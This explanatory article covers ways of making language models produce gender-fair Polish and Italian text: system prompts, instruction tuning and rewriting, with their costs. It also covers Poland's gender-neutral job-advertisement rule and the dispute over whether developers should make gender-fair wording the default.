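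Professional translators also rewrite machine output by hand. For *Faster, but not less demanding* (2025), twelve language professionals either translated three English texts into German or corrected machine translations of them. They used neutral wording in one text, inclusive characters such as the gender star in another, and a new system of pronouns and endings in the third. Correcting was usually faster than translating, but the professionals still found it demanding, so the machine draft apparently reduced typing more than thinking. All three texts mentioned non-binary people, for whom a paired form would be wrong, so texts that don't mention them may be easier.

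### Does any released model write gender-fairly by default?

The Polish PLLuM models would be an obvious place for gender-fair defaults. The Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs funded them, IPIS came from the same project, and PLLuM includes a prototype assistant for the government's mObywatel platform.

The standard PLLuM models almost certainly lack training in gender-fair writing. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki et al., 2025) sorts the project's human-written instructions into twelve broad categories, none of them devoted to gender-fair writing. Questions about knowledge make up 43 percent of the instructions, text generation 25 percent and translation 1 percent. PLLuM-12B also scored below 4 percent in gender-fair proofreading before Wróblewska and Żuk tuned it. Anyone who wants a gender-fair Polish model has to choose one of the specially tuned versions.

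Teaching a general model to use gender-fair language might not take many examples. Pęzik and colleagues found that fewer than 100 well-written e-mails were enough to teach their models Polish e-mail conventions, such as starting the line after the greeting with a lowercase letter. Gender agreement is much harder to learn than a capitalisation rule. The e-mails also matched the task that users would later give the model, which the IPIS proofreading items do not.

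PLLuM also has a layer that checks and corrects answers after generation, using fixed rules and trained classifiers to catch unsafe, false or private content. A developer could add a gender-fair rewriter at the same stage.

General models may already use gender-fair forms sometimes. Pęzik and colleagues print a Polish e-mail in the style of GPT-4 to show how English habits carry over into Polish. The e-mail contains *Chciałabym/chciałbym* ("I would like" in the feminine and the masculine), which suits a writer of unknown gender, but one e-mail isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

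### What each route costs

| | System prompt | Instruction tuning | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Control of the prompt | The model's weights | The finished text |
| Preparation | Written rules, perhaps a few examples | Examples in the right language, probably thousands | Rules for a general model, or sentence pairs for a trained one |
| Extra work per text | Reading the rules | None | Generating the text again |
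| Switching off | Remove the instruction | Go back to the original weights | Skip the step |
| New language norms | Edit the rules | Write new examples and train again | Edit the rules or train again |
| Checking for errors | Read the final text | Read the final text | Compare the two versions |

Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle to training a small model. Majczyk won the Polish proofreading competition with a desktop and a laptop graphics card, each with 16 gigabytes of memory. The 8 billion weights of Qwen3-8B would fill such a card at the usual 16 bits each:

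8 billion × 16 bits = 16 gigabytes

Majczyk used a version of the model that stores its weights in about 4 bits each, or 4 gigabytes in total, which left memory for training. Piergentili tuned Italian models of similar size on machines with four 64-gigabyte data-centre cards, so researchers with more equipment also use tuning. The human-written examples are probably the larger expense. Majczyk could take them from IPIS, but most languages have no such dataset.

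None of these studies measured the delay or the price per text. In the Polish proofreading task, the long system prompt makes the average input almost seven times as long. This adds less delay and expense than the ratio suggests, because a model processes input faster than it generates output, and software can store the processed prompt for reuse. A much shorter instruction may also be enough, as it was in the Italian tests.

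Rewriting takes more compute because a second model has to generate the whole text again, even if only a few words change. If both models are equally fast, the user waits about twice as long. A classifier can avoid some of this work by sending the second model only the text that needs a change.

A prompt is the easiest option to update when usage changes. For example, in experiments with Qwen3 32B, Piergentili only had to edit the prompt to make the model recognise sentences without people as a separate category. The small classifier would have needed newly labelled data and more training for the same change.

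Rewriting makes errors easier to catch because the original text still exists, so an editor can highlight every change and let the writer reject it. With a system prompt or a tuned model, there is no earlier version to compare against unless the organisation generates one.

Privacy can also limit the choice. Piazza Copernico uses commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic for creative projects without sensitive data, but prefers to run models on its own machines when privacy matters. That rules out GPT-4.1, the best model in the test for Italian rewriting. Piergentili also concentrated on tuning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters for privacy reasons, since a company could realistically run models of that size itself.

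### Official rules on job advertisements

In Poland, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2025), an amendment to the Labour Code, has required employers to use gender-neutral job advertisements and job titles since 24 December 2025.

"Neutral" has a broader meaning here than in research on gender-neutral forms. According to gov.pl's *Nowelizacja Kodeksu pracy* (2025), the government's guidance for civil service recruitment, the law doesn't prescribe a method. The guidance recommends either neutral wording with *osoba* (person) or both gendered forms:

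- *kandydatki i kandydaci* (candidates)
- *specjalista/specjalistka* (specialist)
- *kobieta/mężczyzna* (woman/man), or the abbreviation K/M

The whole advertisement has to be neutral, so correcting the job title alone is not enough. A language model could help with the rest of the text, for example by correcting a masculine adjective that describes the ideal candidate.

A model tuned on IPIS might not follow this guidance. The government recommends pairs joined by "and" for the text of advertisements in general. Wróblewska and Żuk's rules for official documents allow such pairs only when the text addresses the reader, with shorter forms preferred elsewhere. The IPIS rules also allow gender stars, which do not appear in the government's examples. An office that wanted to follow the guidance closely would need to give the model further instructions or edit its output.

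*Meskie formy powoli odchodza do lamusa* (2026), an analysis by the recruitment firm Grupa Progres, found in January that most companies had not yet adapted their advertisements to comply. Some public offices and courts still used only the traditional titles.

In March 2026, opposition members of parliament proposed repealing the rule. In the Sejm's *Projekt ustawy o zmianie ustawy* (2026), they argue that the rule makes advertisements harder to read and exposes employers to disputes over purely linguistic mistakes. They also object that a committee added it late, without consulting employers or workers. They think the general ban on discrimination, which would stay in force, protects applicants well enough.

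The proposal describes public opposition as widespread but cites no poll. It also wrongly claims that EU law doesn't require neutral job titles. Article 5 of the EU's 2023 pay transparency directive, which gov.pl quotes, requires employers to ensure that vacancy notices and job titles are gender-neutral. The sponsors are right that this article doesn't prescribe particular word forms.

A further amendment, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy* (2026), changed the neighbouring articles on discrimination in June 2026, but not the advertising rule. Under it, a person whose employer breaks the principle of equal treatment is entitled to compensation of at least the minimum wage, or to damages. The amendment doesn't specify whether a masculine job title would be enough for a claim.

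Other institutions restrict which gender-fair forms their writers may use. The experts who wrote the training examples for Italian public offices excluded asterisks and the schwa because of screen readers. Piazza Copernico's project also kept to standard Italian, because the schwa would look out of place in most corporate texts. A model that always used symbols would be unsuitable for both, even if it placed them accurately.

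### The dispute over defaults

Supporters of built-in gender-fair language argue that an optional feature reaches mainly people who already want it, while everyone else keeps getting masculine forms and probably never looks for the setting. Schmidt and Hess add that the use of masculine forms can reinforce itself, because users write prompts in the masculine, models reproduce those forms, and the output ends up on websites from which developers collect new training data. They don't measure how strong this effect is.

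The main objection is that a developer would be choosing a contested style for millions of people. Piergentili works on gender-fair technology and wants more of it, but argues against imposing it everywhere. When Google Docs began suggesting gender-inclusive wording, many users complained that the suggestions were unwarranted or too broad, even though they could ignore them. Automatic changes would probably annoy users more.

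People's preferences also depend on the text. In a survey that Piergentili reports, participants accepted neutral language more readily in formal contexts than in informal ones, and preferred simple word swaps to restructured sentences. Using the same setting for legal notices and messages to friends would therefore suit few of them.

An untuned model also imposes a style, since it writes generic masculines for people who didn't ask for them. The two sides disagree about whether that counts as a choice. The sponsors of the Polish repeal see the traditional titles as established usage and think anyone who wants to change them has to justify it. Supporters of gender-fair language reply that the masculine was never neutral, and the experiments with German readers support them on that point. The experiments don't settle which form should replace it or who should choose.

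Errors are a more practical reason for caution. Even the best tuned Polish models make some wrong edits, and if edits were applied by default, the wrong ones would reach users who don't know the model is changing anything. If the edits are shown as suggestions instead, the writer can reject the wrong ones.

For now, it seems more reasonable for an organisation to set the default for each kind of text than for a developer to set one for everyone. A Polish employer is legally responsible for its job advertisements, whichever model drafts them, so it has good reason to require gender-fair wording there and to check the result. It can leave private e-mails alone. The manager at Piazza Copernico wanted to agree the rules with diversity offices, so that these offices could add their own guidelines. The developer hoped that staff without technical training would eventually be able to edit the prompts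 and start new training rounds themselves.
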